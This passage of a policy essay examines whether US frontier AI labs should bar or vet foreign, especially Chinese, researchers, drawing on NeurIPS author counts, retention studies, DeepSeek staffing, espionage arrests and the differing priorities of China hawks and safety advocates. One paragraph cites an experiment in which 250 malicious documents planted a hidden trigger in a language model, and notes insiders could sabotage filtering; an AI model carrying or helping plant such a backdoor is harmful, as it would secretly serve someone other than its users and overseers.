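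| Share of NeurIPS authors | 2019 (MacroPolo) | 2022 (Carnegie) | 2025 (Carnegie) | 2025 (The Economist) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First degree in China | 29% | 46% | 57% | 51% |
| Work in the United States | 59% | 46% | 34% | 32% |
| Work in China | 11% | 27% | 41% | 37% |
| Of those with Chinese first degrees, work in China | 37% | 57% | 69% | 68% |

Because the conference has grown quickly, the United States can have more authors than before and still a smaller share of the total, so the falling share does not show that researchers are leaving in large numbers. American research has not become less dependent on China either. Ma and Yang found that among authors working in the United States, the share with a Chinese first degree rose by four percentage points after 2022. In The Economist's smaller sample, that share was about 35 per cent.

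Ma and Yang's figures also allow a rough estimate of how far the United States depends on researchers from all foreign countries combined. Of every 100 researchers in their group, 13 took their first degree in the United States and 34 work there. About 12 of those 13 stayed (the retention rate is 89 per cent), so about 22 of the 34, nearly two-thirds, took their first degree abroad.

Khawam and Schnabel write in Just Security that 72 per cent of China-educated researchers now work at American institutions, a far more comforting figure. They credit MacroPolo, but the number appears on a web page called *The Global AI Talent Tracker*. It is safer to ignore the number, because the page also puts the share remaining in China at only 11 per cent, which contradicts the 68 or 69 per cent in the two recent counts, and its figure for American institutions, 59 per cent, is the same as MacroPolo's result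 for 2019.

### Why authors are a poor guide to lab staff

Frontier labs keep much of their best work secret, so many of their researchers have little to present at NeurIPS. In China, by contrast, academics often need conference papers for promotion, and companies that release their models openly also publish more. The Economist makes both points about its own data. The counts therefore probably exaggerate China's lead, and they represent researchers at American universities better than those at OpenAI or Anthropic.

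A first degree is also an unreliable sign of nationality. Brookings' *US security and immigration policies threaten its AI leadership* gives the example of Ricky Wang, who worked on Sora, OpenAI's video model. Wang grew up in China and finished school in Nanjing but took his first degree at Berkeley, so a count based on first degrees would classify him as American talent. The same count would classify a Tsinghua graduate as Chinese even if they became a US citizen fifteen years ago.

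Two limited pieces of evidence concern the labs' own staff. The Economist looked up 483 people whom OpenAI credited for its GPT-5 model and found that 15 per cent, or about 72 people, had at least one degree from a Chinese institution. The credits include marketing, design and leadership staff, so the share among researchers may be higher. Mark Zuckerberg named 11 researchers who were joining Meta's Superintelligence Lab when he announced it in June 2025. All 11 were immigrants and seven were born in China, according to *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (Metz and Tan, 2025). These star recruits are not typical of a lab's workforce, and neither figure separates citizens from non-citizens.

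The labs could easily report how many of their researchers are immigrants, because they already know each employee's immigration status from hiring and export checks. No lab has explained why it hasn't done so, but the reasons are easy to guess. A high number would bring more letters from senators. A breakdown by team would help rivals recruit researchers and help a foreign intelligence service decide whom to approach.

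### Whether Chinese researchers stay

MacroPolo's 2019 sample contained 675 authors, of whom 100 had first degrees from Chinese universities and were doing research at American institutions. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, looked up where those 100 people were six years later. Eighty-seven were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese ones, and three were in other countries. Of the 87 at American institutions, 41 worked for companies, 40 were professors, and six were finishing doctorates or postdoctoral posts.

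Those six years included the China Initiative, long visa delays and the pandemic. About 90 per cent of Chinese researchers who come to the United States for a doctorate have historically stayed, so the new hostility made little visible difference to this group. With a sample of 100, the true rate could lie between about 79 and 92 per cent, but even 79 per cent would be high.

The average doesn't show how much a few departures can matter. Two of the ten who went to China founded companies, two took senior posts at large technology firms, and five became professors at leading universities. One of the founders, Yang Zhilin, started Moonshot AI in 2023. Its Kimi models are now among the best that anyone can download, and many American start-ups build on them.

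More recent cohorts may also behave differently from those who had settled in the United States by 2019. The Economist found that, among Chinese NeurIPS authors with graduate degrees from abroad, the share who had returned to China rose from 12 per cent in 2019 to 28 per cent in 2025. Sheehan and Zhuang worry less about researchers leaving the United States than about new ones no longer coming.

### DeepSeek's home-grown researchers

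*A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025), a study of the Chinese company DeepSeek from the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford, seems at first to contradict Carnegie's finding. It examines the 223 researchers who wrote the company's first five papers, using career histories from OpenAlex, a public catalogue of research, which had affiliations for 201 of them. Of these, 111 had spent their entire careers at Chinese institutions. Forty-nine had held an American affiliation, 31 of them for only a year. Nine had spent five years or more in the United States, and only three of them were still there.

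A June 2026 update from the Hoover Institution covered seven papers and 356 authors. Of the 271 with known affiliations, 53.5 per cent had never left Chinese institutions, a share nearly unchanged from before. Of the authors who had moved between countries, 70.3 per cent ended up in China. The 80 with American experience were the most cited group. Johnston and Zegart conclude that American institutions are training people who leave.

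DeepSeek's staff is the wrong sample for measuring how common that is, because people who work for a Chinese company mostly chose to work in China, just as Google's California staff mostly chose to stay in America. Sheehan and Zhuang started with researchers in the United States and tracked them over time, which is the right way to measure how many leave.

Some of the OpenAlex records also look doubtful. The American institutions in the 2025 study include Boston Children's Hospital, the drug company Pfizer and a Florida health firm. A few AI engineers may have worked in such places, but some of these records more likely belong to other scientists with the same names. The Economist found that none of the core contributors to R1, the model that made DeepSeek famous, held a degree from outside China. If Zegart and Johnston overcounted the American connections, that strengthens their other conclusion,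 that China can now train frontier researchers who never pass through the United States. No rule about staff at American labs will affect those researchers.

### The argument that exclusion helps China

Khawam and Schnabel argue that presuming every foreign national to be a risk would undercut the advantage that vetting is supposed to protect. They expect that researchers shut out of the best work will leave, China will recruit them, and American labs will fall behind. ITIF, a Washington think tank that studies technology policy, adds in *AI Is Powering the US Economy, but Who's Powering AI?* (2025) that the contest for talent is largely zero-sum, since every Chinese-born researcher the United States attracts is one fewer for China.

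This argument is weakest where it assumes that researchers excluded from a lab will leave the country. A researcher who loses access to one company's models can take on other work there, join a company without such a rule, or become a professor, as 40 of Carnegie's 87 did. A government order covering every frontier lab would rule out moving to another one to avoid the restriction. People on work visas would be under the most pressure because they need an employer to sponsor them, while green-card holders could take their time finding other work.

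Where researchers go when American labs turn them away depends on where they come from. The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) reports that for every 30 Chinese researchers working on AI in the United States in 2025, only one researcher in China had made the opposite journey, despite generous grants and a new Chinese visa for scientists. A British or Indian engineer turned away by an American lab would probably go to London, Toronto or Bangalore. The argument that exclusion strengthens China therefore applies mainly to barring Chinese citizens. If all foreign nationals were barred, the labs would lose many more people, but friendly countries would get most of the benefit.

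Chinese researchers can find work in China. The Qiming Plan, a government recruitment programme, offers salaries above 700,000 yuan (about $100,000), research money and help with housing. The pay is modest by the standards of American labs, and private companies may be the greater attraction. In The News International's *China overtakes US as top workplace for AI researchers* (2026), Ma says that China has built a "formidable" AI industry and describes the shift as both a push from America and a pull from China. Early-career researchers who had moved back told The Economist about good jobs, interesting work and being near their families, though some still thought the United States had the better research environment.

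Yang himself was drawn away almost entirely by the chance to start a company. Apple wanted to hire him, and he could have had a postdoctoral post at Stanford or MIT, according to The Straits Times' *Why the US is losing Chinese AI stars* (2026). His doctoral supervisor recalled that Yang would have regretted never trying to start a company. A more welcoming security policy would not have kept him, though an easier route for immigrant founders might have.

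Exclusion probably does more damage among people who have not yet arrived. A student in Beijing choosing between Stanford and Tsinghua has a reason to stay home if she expects American labs to reject her after she graduates. Some students who choose to come are turned away. In 2025 Purdue University withdrew offers to more than 100 graduate students, most of them Chinese, after members of Congress asked for details of its researchers' ties to China. Zegart and Johnston warn in a Hoover Institution summary that visa restrictions on Chinese students might speed up China's own training of researchers. But the share of China-educated authors who work in China was already rising for other reasons, and nobody has separated the effect of American policy from the effect of better Chinese universities.

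### What leavers would take with them

A lab that excludes a researcher to protect its secrets has usually already shown her some of them. If she then moves to a competitor in Shanghai, trade-secret law forbids her to use them, but an American company would struggle to prove that she did, or to enforce a judgment there. A poorly designed ban could therefore send abroad the knowledge it was meant to protect. The United States did something similar when it let the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen go to China.

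AI knowledge becomes outdated faster than knowledge of rocketry did. If the computing power needed for a given result keeps halving every eight months, a two-year-old method needs about eight times as much as a current one. A researcher's talent for finding improvements lasts much longer. If she changed jobs, her new employer would benefit from it for years without breaking any law.

A lab applying a restriction should consider what its researchers already know. If it moves a researcher off the most sensitive project but keeps her employed on good terms, what she knows goes out of date while she still works there. If it dismisses her on the day the rule takes effect, she leaves with current knowledge. A bar on new hires is less risky in this respect than a bar on current staff, because the people turned away haven't seen any of the lab's sensitive work.

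China hawks can answer that openness also transfers knowledge to China. Most of the returnees in the Hoover data learned their trade at American universities without stealing anything. *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026) quotes an analyst, identified only as Li of RSIS, a graduate school in Singapore, who expects tighter rules to slow the movement of students and mid-career engineers. "What stops moving is the tacit layer," Li said, meaning the know-how that people carry with them but never write down. Li regards this as a loss, but someone who wants above all to slow China down might regard it as the purpose of the policy, at least while the United States has more to teach China than to learn from it.

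### Could Americans replace them?

A lab that lost a tenth of its researchers would not necessarily lose a tenth of its progress, because it could afford to raise pay, hire from universities and finance, and retrain physicists and software engineers. But if every lab did this at once, they would mainly be taking people from one another and from the universities that train new researchers. Most graduate students in AI-related fields at those universities are themselves from abroad.

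Training more Americans is slower, and the US population is too small to match China's numbers. China awarded about 1.7 million first degrees in science and engineering in 2020 and the United States about 500,000, according to 凤凰网's *华盛顿邮报：全球AI精英六成来自中国，最强论文也都出自中国* (2026), a Chinese news site's summary of an article by Ma in The Washington Post. China has more than four times as many people, so the United States awarded slightly more of these degrees per head. Better schools would help, and both the Carnegie and Hoover researchers recommend them. Ma wants Washington to revoke an order from President Trump's first term that restricts the entry of Chinese graduate students.

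AI may reduce the labs' dependence on immigrant researchers. Models now write most of the code at the leading labs and do a growing share of the research. A lab that needs fewer people to run experiments could more easily find them among US citizens and could vet each of them more thoroughly. On this view, the dependence is real but temporary, and a nationality bar will hinder the labs less each year.

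There are good reasons to doubt that automation will make the labs less dependent on immigrant researchers. As AI takes over routine work, the labs still need people who can decide which experiments to run and notice when a result is wrong. These people are scarce, and many are immigrants. Each now directs far more research, so losing one sets a lab back further. Employees also increasingly work through the lab's internal models, so a researcher who loses access to them, as Anthropic's foreign staff did for two weeks in June 2026, can contribute very little, even to projects that are not secret.

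The same change weakens the claim that researchers who leave would strengthen China. A researcher who moves from San Francisco to Hangzhou loses access to the best American models and the chips that run them, and so may be much less productive. The long-term harm from losing students also matters less if AI does most research by the time they would have graduated. Nobody has measured these effects, but they make it unwise to project the labs' needs from figures about conference papers in 2022, or even 2025.

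### Leaving over a lab's view of China

Yao Shunyu, a Chinese researcher, left Anthropic for Google in 2025, partly because Anthropic's executives had publicly described China as a serious security threat. His is the clearest public case of a researcher leaving because of a lab's position on China, and it involved no vetting rule. "I strongly disagree with the anti-China statements," Yao wrote in a blog post that Metz and Tan quote. He believed that most of his colleagues would disagree with them too, but he saw no way to stay.

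Yao gave this as one reason among others, and he went to another American frontier lab, so China gained nothing from Anthropic's loss. Still, his departure suggests that labs compete on how welcome they make Chinese staff feel, and that the strictest labs will lose people to the others first. A lab considering a nationality bar therefore has a commercial reason to want the government to impose it on every lab.

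Nobody can say how many others have left quietly or turned down an offer, because people rarely publish their reasons for declining a job. Many Chinese researchers told Metz and Tan that they avoid travelling abroad because they fear American officials will not let them back in. That fear may even raise the number who stay.

Matt Sheehan argues that the benefits of hiring Chinese researchers far outweigh the risk of espionage. Helen Toner, then the interim head of CSET, told the same reporters that people see a wider crackdown on Chinese talent as a "real threat to US companies' edge in AI". Sheehan's retention data support his claim about the benefits but don't cover espionage. A single theft of a valuable method could outweigh the contributions of many ordinary researchers, so his comparison is a judgement that the data cannot prove.

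### Faster citizenship and the White House strategy

Katrina Mulligan, who has a senior national-security role at OpenAI, argued in April 2026 that foreign staff should have an "accelerated pathway to citizenship". She described foreign hires as a "national strategic asset", according to *An FBI arrest revives fears that U.S. tech companies are hiring spies* (Dwoskin, Duncan and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI has an interest in such a pathway, since it competes for these workers and spends time and money on their visas.

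Under the proposal, a lab would no longer need an export licence for a researcher who naturalised, nationality bars would no longer apply to her, and she would have a stronger reason to stay. But if her parents lived in China, they would still be there, and some researchers would refuse to give up their Chinese citizenship to naturalise.

With faster citizenship, nationality rules would also stop applying sooner to someone who does pose a risk. Abdulrahman Alfozan had lived in the United States for more than a decade and held a green card when the FBI arrested him over the recorder at OpenAI. If the allegations against him are true, an accelerated route might have made such a person a citizen by then. Mulligan's idea is easier to defend if applicants get a quick decision in exchange for a serious individual check, for example one as thorough as a clearance investigation.

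The administration moved some way towards the labs' position in August 2026. Its new science and technology strategy promises to strengthen the workforce by "attracting and retaining top-tier global talent" in fields critical to national security. *White House S&T strategy calls for new approaches to safeguard US research* (Graham, 2026) contrasts this with the previous year's National Security Strategy, which said that global talent "undercuts American workers". The new strategy also calls for better protection of research, so the administration evidently thinks the two aims are compatible.

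Visa policy has yet to follow. Stan reports that by late September the administration was proposing a fee of $103,265 for each new H-1B, the main visa for skilled workers. A frontier lab can pay that for a researcher it badly wants, but start-ups and university departments, where many researchers spend their first years in the country, often cannot.

### The case for hiring more Americans

Some critics think the labs chose this dependence and should reverse it. Splice Today's *America's AI Boom Comes With a National Security Question* (2026), an opinion article, calls for thorough background checks, divided access to model weights, FBI liaison officers inside the labs and, above all, companies "with more American-born talent leading the way". The article accepts that most Chinese-born engineers are not spies. Its best argument, about reciprocity, is that no Chinese lab would let an American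 lead the training of its main model and fly home for Thanksgiving without surveillance.

That may well be true, but it is an odd model to copy, because China's difficulty in attracting foreign researchers is one of its few clear disadvantages in AI. An American lab that became equally closed would give up its advantage in recruiting them. The article also gives no estimate of how many qualified Americans the labs are overlooking.

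"American-born" is a poor criterion in any case. It excludes naturalised citizens, and a lab that preferred American-born applicants to them would be discriminating by national origin, which Title VII forbids. The criterion would also have ruled out many of the industry's leaders. In October 2026, a few days before Alfozan's arrest, President Trump gave national medals to six technology leaders for contributions to American innovation. Dwoskin and colleagues note that five of the six were immigrants, including Sergey Brin of Google and Elon Musk.

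The more moderate version of the view deserves more serious consideration. A lab that relies on China for much of its senior staff is vulnerable to decisions by the US and Chinese governments, even if no employee is a spy. A US export order could cut those people off overnight, as happened at Anthropic, and China could forbid its citizens to leave after a visit home. Funding American doctoral students and recruiting from more countries would reduce that risk without removing any current employees.

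## Why China hawks and safety advocates disagree

A China hawk and a safety advocate could agree on how often insiders steal, what the law allows and how many immigrants the labs employ, and still want different rules for a lab's Chinese staff. They disagree about four questions: whom a lab should keep out, what loss would count as a disaster, how much harm losing a researcher does, and how far the government should control access. The typical hawk therefore favours rules about nationality, while the typical safety advocate favours checks on everyone who can reach a dangerous model. But each camp is also divided over government control, and safety advocates who want government protection can end up with a nationality rule they did not ask for.

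### Keeping out Beijing, or everyone

Harris and Harris think other foreign powers have probably penetrated the labs too. They concentrate on China because it has the engineers, the electricity and, for now, enough chips to compete seriously with the United States. On this view, a thief's ability to exploit a stolen model matters as much as the theft, and China has more of that ability than any other adversary. A rule about Chinese citizens therefore seems to focus on the right country.

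Safety advocates worry about more people than China hawks do, including Russian intelligence officers, criminal gangs, and American employees who might leak the weights out of anger or principle. A rule about Chinese citizens does not stop any of these people.

People can interpret the arrest of Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at OpenAI, very differently. The Department of Justice reported in *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) that OpenAI staff found an audio recorder on 30 September 2026, hidden in toilet paper in a room where he had no authority to attend meetings. ABC News reported in *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (2026) that the FBI arrested him days before a one-way flight to Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors have not charged him with espionage. Jay Clayton, the Director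 of National Intelligence, still said the case underscored why America had to win the global AI race, although Saudi Arabia is not its main rival.

Others concluded that the labs should trust fewer foreigners, whatever their nationality. Palmer Luckey, who founded the weapons maker Anduril, and the venture capitalist Shaun Maguire again called for the industry to focus on hiring US citizens. Maguire accused Silicon Valley of "maximum naivete" about foreign spies, according to a Washington Post report quoted in Slashdot's *Saudi OpenAI Employee's Arrest Revives Fears US Tech Companies Are Hiring Spies* (2026). A safety advocate could instead conclude from the same arrest that labs have to check everyone, because the next suspect might come from any country, including the United States.

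### What would count as a disaster

China hawks judge the theft of a model mainly by how it affects America's lead. Yusuf Mahmood directs AI policy at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports President Trump's agenda. In his April 2026 testimony to a House committee, *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, he said Chinese models were about seven months behind American ones. A hawk would see a theft that closed that gap as a disaster, but a theft by a gang with few chips as an ordinary crime. A safety advocate would worry about both, because either would leave a dangerous model outside its developer's control.

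Some invented figures show how this difference can lead to different rules even if both camps accept the same facts. Suppose a lab faces a 10 per cent chance each year that an insider will steal a model's weights. The risk has four parts:

- a 3 per cent chance that a Chinese national will steal them for Beijing;
- a 1 per cent chance that someone else will steal them for Beijing;
- a 2 per cent chance that an employee will steal them for another government;
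- a 4 per cent chance that an employee will sell or leak them for private reasons.

The lab can bar Chinese nationals, check every insider in a way that prevents half of all thefts, or do both.

| Policy | Yearly chance of a theft for Beijing | Yearly chance of a theft by any insider |
|---|---|---|
| No vetting | 4% | 10% |
| Bar on Chinese nationals | 1% | 7% |
| Checks on every insider | 2% | 5% |
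| Both | 0.5% | 3.5% |

A hawk who looks only at the middle column will prefer the bar, while a safety advocate who looks at the last column will prefer the checks, and neither is wrong about the facts.

The hawk's preference for the bar assumes that weights stolen for private reasons do not reach Beijing. But a thief can pass the weights on, and if someone posts them online, Beijing can download them. Suppose that half of the thefts for private reasons ended with Beijing getting a copy. Its yearly chance of obtaining the model would then be 6 per cent without vetting, and 3 per cent under either the bar or the checks. A hawk would have no reason to prefer the bar, even if Beijing did not respond to it by recruiting other employees.

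The table also shows that if a lab already checks everyone, adding the bar lowers the risk by another 1.5 percentage points in both columns. Safety advocates therefore can't dismiss the bar as useless and have to argue that its drawbacks outweigh that reduction.

### What it costs to lose a researcher

China hawks believe that excluding a researcher weakens the United States in its AI race with China, and does more damage if China then hires her. Safety advocates may care less about the race. Some would welcome slower progress on more powerful models, so losing a few talented engineers would not in itself trouble them.

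Safety advocates would object if security measures slowed safety research. *Implications of the AI Security Gap*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that strong security would do so. Researchers do much of their safety work by experimenting on the most capable model available, for example by trying different kinds of safety training and looking for holes in the system that monitors the model. This work requires wide access to new models, but under strict security fewer people would have access, and those who did would have to wait for permission to run experiments or use particular tools.

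Most of these delays would come from restrictions on daily work and would affect Americans too. A thorough background check might reduce the delays if the lab then gave wider access to those who passed. But a lab that both vetted and restricted everybody could slow safety research more than a nationality bar would, because a bar leaves the remaining staff free to work as before. Safety advocates who favour universal measures need to take this possible slowdown into account.

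Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former member of OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people, offers a reason for both camps to value the same researchers. In June 2024 he argued in Dwarkesh Patel's podcast interview *Leopold Aschenbrenner* that a secure lead over China would give American developers time to work on safety. With a six-month lead, they could shift computing power from building stronger models to making sure they could control them, but he thought they would be afraid to slow down if China were only three months behind. If he is right, researchers who extend the lead also contribute to safety, provided that someone uses the extra time for it, which a lead does not guarantee.

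### Who should control access

Many people in both camps doubt that private companies can prevent theft by a determined state. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites RAND's finding that such theft may be impossible to prevent without government help, and considers an extreme response in which the government takes over the most advanced AI development. In 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AI.

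Aschenbrenner told Patel that a well-run company could resist ordinary economic espionage. He noted that trading firms keep strategies secret for years, even though an employee could give away most of their value in an hour's phone call. But he did not think a company could withstand the full effort of China's Ministry of State Security. To do so, he said, a lab would need computers cut off from outside networks, secure rooms for its staff, vetted hardware and "intense security clearance procedures for employees". He made a similar case in *Lock Down the Labs*, a 2024 essay in his Situational Awareness series, where he complained that labs compared their security with that of "random tech startups" rather than that of key defence projects.

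Arnold proposes sorting models into three tiers by how dangerous they are. The government would leave low-risk models almost alone. For the middle tier, it would require safety evaluations and enforce secrecy for weights and new methods. Staff working on the highest tier would need federal vetting, a clearance and continuing security training. A model's tier would depend on abilities such as making decisions by itself, planning strategically and resisting changes to its goals.

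Arnold's three tiers do not mention nationality, but his plan would require a security clearance for access to the most dangerous models. Current rules limit clearances to US citizens, with rare exceptions, so the plan would exclude nearly all foreign staff from those models. Aschenbrenner's plan would have much the same effect. To avoid this, the government would have to create an authorisation for AI secrets that non-citizens could realistically obtain.

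Not all China hawks want more state control. Mahmood credits American success in AI to private competition and presents nationalisation as a step that China might take out of desperation. He would still let the Pentagon set minimum security standards for every large lab. Hawks who distrust federal management may prefer a nationality bar because it requires very little.

### Hawks who want Chinese scientists to stay

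At a Senate hearing on the Energy Department's laboratories (*Senate Hearing 119-45*), a speaker warned that China had lured back researchers whom American taxpayers had helped train. The speaker said some of them were now helping China develop hypersonic missiles, warheads that penetrate deep underground, and advanced submarines. A China hawk could conclude either that the laboratories should never have admitted these researchers or that the United States should have given them more reason to stay.

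Senator Cotton and his colleagues favour keeping Chinese researchers out. Lyons and the Harris brothers want to keep attracting them but vet them more carefully. Katrina Mulligan of OpenAI, who argues for faster citizenship on national-security grounds, estimated that only half of the world's 300 best AI researchers were American, according to the Post report carried by Slashdot. If she is roughly right, a lab that hired only Americans would exclude about half of those researchers.

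The two groups of hawks also need to consider what limits Chinese espionage. If every Chinese employee brings the same small chance of spying, doubling their number doubles the expected number of spies. But an intelligence service also needs officers to find recruits, win them over and collect what they steal. If Beijing has only enough officers to run a few agents in the industry, hiring more Chinese researchers adds talent without adding many spies. The truth probably lies between these cases, since more employees would also give the service more people to choose from. Outsiders have no way to measure how much the number of spies would rise.

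Each group can find an example in the history of the atomic bomb. Aschenbrenner told Patel how the physicist Leo Szilard pressed Enrico Fermi to keep quiet about measurements showing that graphite would work in a reactor. Fermi thought the demand absurd but eventually agreed. German scientists, who had concluded that graphite would not work, pursued heavy water instead and fell further behind. Aschenbrenner tells the story as an argument for secrecy, but the two men who kept the secret were immigrants, a Hungarian and an Italian, and neither was yet a US citizen. The spies in the later Manhattan Project included German-born Klaus Fuchs and New York-born Theodore Hall, who both passed its secrets to the Soviet Union.

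### Mahmood's testimony

Mahmood makes nearly every argument that usually leads to a nationality bar. He lists compromised insiders, alongside hacking, among the most serious threats to American labs, and says an AI company's secrets are only as safe as its least trustworthy researcher. To show that many researchers in the labs are Chinese, he cites MacroPolo's finding that 38 per cent of conference authors at American institutions had first degrees from Chinese universities, and he assumes that the vast majority of them are Chinese nationals. He also claims that China's National Intelligence Law leaves such researchers "little choice" but to obey Beijing, a stronger reading than the law's wording supports.

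He then makes seven recommendations, none of which restricts whom a lab may employ or requires it to vet anyone:

- a task force against distillation;
- protection for employees who report security weaknesses;
- minimum security standards from the Pentagon;
- voluntary exercises in which the National Security Agency (NSA) imitates a foreign attack, including one that uses an insider;
- an intelligence estimate of China's AI progress;
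- $50 million to $100 million a year for the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models and has received about $30 million in total since 2023;
- formal authority and funding for a new State Department bureau on emerging threats.

Mahmood does not explain the gap between his warning and his remedies. He may think foreign talent is worth the risk, since he lists the ability to attract it among the advantages Chinese companies lack. He may also expect the Pentagon's standards to cover staffing, which would leave the decision about nationality to the Pentagon.

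A safety advocate could support almost the whole list. Mahmood even relies on safety specialists' research when he discusses a threat that matters to both camps, that someone might corrupt a model during training. In one experiment he cites, 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a hidden trigger in a model with 13 billion parameters, and larger models did not require more documents than smaller ones. An insider could help such an attack by sabotaging the filters that remove malicious documents. Mahmood worries about a model that secretly serves Beijing, but a safety advocate would be just as alarmed by one that secretly served a criminal or the head of the lab.

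### Aschenbrenner's warning at OpenAI

Aschenbrenner says that OpenAI treated his concern about Chinese espionage as prejudice. He told Patel that he wrote an internal memo in 2023 describing the company's protection against foreign theft as badly inadequate. He shared it with colleagues and some senior managers, and most of them called it helpful. A few weeks later, after a major security incident, he sent it to members of the board. The human resources department then gave him a formal warning, and someone there told him that worrying about espionage by the Chinese Communist Party was racist and unconstructive.

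OpenAI fired him in 2024. He says the company told him that the earlier warning was why it was firing him rather than reprimanding him again. OpenAI told employees that he had leaked information. He says the supposed leak was a document of safety and security ideas that he had sent to three outside researchers for comment, after removing a reference to a future computing cluster. According to Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*, OpenAI alleged that the document contained sensitive information, which he denies. The company later told The New York Times that his security concerns had not led to his departure.

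Aschenbrenner concedes that he was sometimes undiplomatic, and his account is the only source for the remark about racism. *OpenAI 8 The Right to Warn*, a commentary sympathetic to him, calls the remark "totally absurd". If he has described the memo accurately, that criticism of the remark is fair, because he was complaining about weak defences and nothing in his account suggests that he wanted to treat Chinese colleagues differently.

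A manager might still have worried about how Chinese employees would react to such a memo. When a lab has no stated policy on nationality, staff have to guess what a warning about "the CCP" will mean for them, and some will expect the worst. A policy that clearly applied to everyone would have made it harder to dismiss Aschenbrenner's warning as an attack on colleagues. People who want action against Chinese espionage therefore have a reason to want labs to decide and state openly how they treat nationality.

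### Safety advocates who distrust the remedy

*Peter Jordan's Quick takes* questions the consensus among safety advocates that the labs need better security. Jordan imagines a world in which anyone can easily steal any model. Training one would then bring no profit or military advantage, so few people would pay for it and dangerous AI would arrive later. Security does protect the rewards of racing ahead, but investors have spent enormous sums on labs that could not stop a foreign intelligence service, so today's weak security has hardly discouraged them. In Jordan's world, any dangerous model that somebody did train would also be available to everyone.

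Other safety advocates fear that hawkish measures will speed up a race with China. Patel asked Aschenbrenner why the United States should not start by offering to cooperate. Aschenbrenner replied that an agreement to slow down would be unstable, because a country that cheated and got a few months ahead might win outright. He wants the United States and its allies to secure their secrets and build a clear lead first. They could then offer China a share of the benefits, with enforceable limits on each side's computing power. This plan depends on China accepting that it is the weaker party. If Chinese leaders saw the first stage as preparation for an attack, they might not wait for the offer.

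Vetting could also reduce contact between scientists. Since 2023, the International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought Western researchers such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell together with Chinese colleagues, including Andrew Yao. If a lab counted every Chinese contact against an employee, its safety staff would have good reason to avoid these meetings. Requiring staff only to report the contact would do much less harm.

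The objection with the most recent evidence is that vetting could be used for political control. Grey Dynamics' *Security Clearance as Political Weapon* describes how the second Trump administration has revoked clearances as retribution, harming former officials whose later careers depended on them. Safety researchers at labs sometimes publicly criticise both their employers and the government. If they needed a clearance to keep working, an official could end their careers without proving they had done anything wrong. Aschenbrenner's case suggests that a company can misuse the same kind of power. He says that before OpenAI fired him, its lawyer asked whether he and his team were loyal to the company.

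Several organisations that work on lab security have avoided the question of nationality. Palisade Research, which Jeffrey Ladish directs, does not appear to have published a position on it. The SL5 Task Force bases its draft vetting levels on a person's job, but has not yet decided how labs should run equivalent checks on non-citizens. Their silence makes it easier for them to work with hawks, but it also leaves unclear whether they would oppose a bar on foreign nationals if a hawkish partner proposed one.

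### Would graded vetting satisfy both camps?

Graded vetting would give each camp much of what it wants. Labs would ask researchers about foreign contacts, money and family, as hawks want and most labs may not do today. They would also vet Americans as well as foreigners, which safety advocates want.

A hawk's strongest objection is that the system would clear people whom Beijing could later coerce, and that one such person might be enough. Grading the checks makes this problem worse for research secrets because, as Mahmood points out, a broad group of engineers, researchers and support staff needs access to them. If a lab reserved its deepest checks for the few people able to copy the weights, most of those secrets would be known to people it had examined less closely. It could extend the deepest checks to everyone who knew something valuable, but then the checks would hardly be graded.

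The most serious objection from safety advocates is that vetting strict enough to reassure a hawk would rely on confidential government recommendations, which a lab would rarely dare to refuse. A critic of the government might then lose access as easily as a spy. Mahmood's proposal to protect employees who report security weaknesses would help, but it would not cover a researcher who warned the public about a model's dangers or about the government's use of it. A right to appeal to someone outside the agency that made the recommendation would offer broader protection.

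Both camps should worry about the personal information that vetting collects. Ladish notes in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* that security clearance forms collect the kind of information a blackmailer needs. Chinese hackers stole about 22 million personnel records from the US government. They could also identify CIA officers who posed as diplomats, because those officers were missing from the stolen database. A lab that gave every employee a similar questionnaire would create a smaller target of the same kind, with records of which researchers had debts, affairs or vulnerable parents.

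Even if a lab solved these problems, the two camps would disagree about what to do when a check was inconclusive. Suppose investigators found nothing against Lin, the imaginary engineer on a work visa, but could not confirm what her father did before he retired in Chengdu. A hawk would follow the clearance system's rule and exclude her. A safety advocate might give her access with closer monitoring, reasoning that the lab also has doubts about some Americans. Both policies could be called "graded vetting", so the two camps could endorse the idea and discover their disagreement only when they wrote the rules for unresolved cases.

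Each side could still find the other's version of vetting a useful second choice. Under either version, a lab that has only commercial background checks would screen the people who can do the most damage more closely. Hawks would have to accept that some Chinese nationals would pass, and safety advocates would have to accept that the government would have a say in who does safety research.

### Has the dispute stopped anything?

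There is no public evidence that disagreement over nationality has defeated a bill, halted a security standard or broken up a joint campaign. Most joint efforts have avoided the disagreement by leaving nationality out.

The Advanced AI Security Readiness Act, which Arnold supports, would have the NSA write a plan for protecting advanced AI from theft. John Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the leading Republican and Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, backed it in 2025. The bill mentions personnel vetting and clearances in a clause about how the government might secure a hypothetical AI project of its own, but it has no nationality rule for private labs.

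In the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, Congress told the Pentagon to develop standards for protecting AI. According to Mahmood, the law set no deadline, and the Pentagon had not published the standards by April 2026. They would apply only to labs with Pentagon contracts.

Two more recent Senate efforts focus on other matters. In August 2026 Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican, and Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced four bills whose stated aims are to tighten export controls, track China's AI capabilities and protect American technology from espionage (IANS, *US senators target China tech loopholes*, 2026). In September other negotiators were working on a draft that would give AI companies a duty of care, let Washington block unsafe models and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Overriding state laws would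 directly affect lab security, because some states have already passed rules on it.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from theft by insiders or outsiders. The advocacy groups Encode and Secure AI Project sponsored it, and Anthropic endorsed it. New York's RAISE Act also imposes security duties. Neither law requires background checks or mentions employees' nationality.

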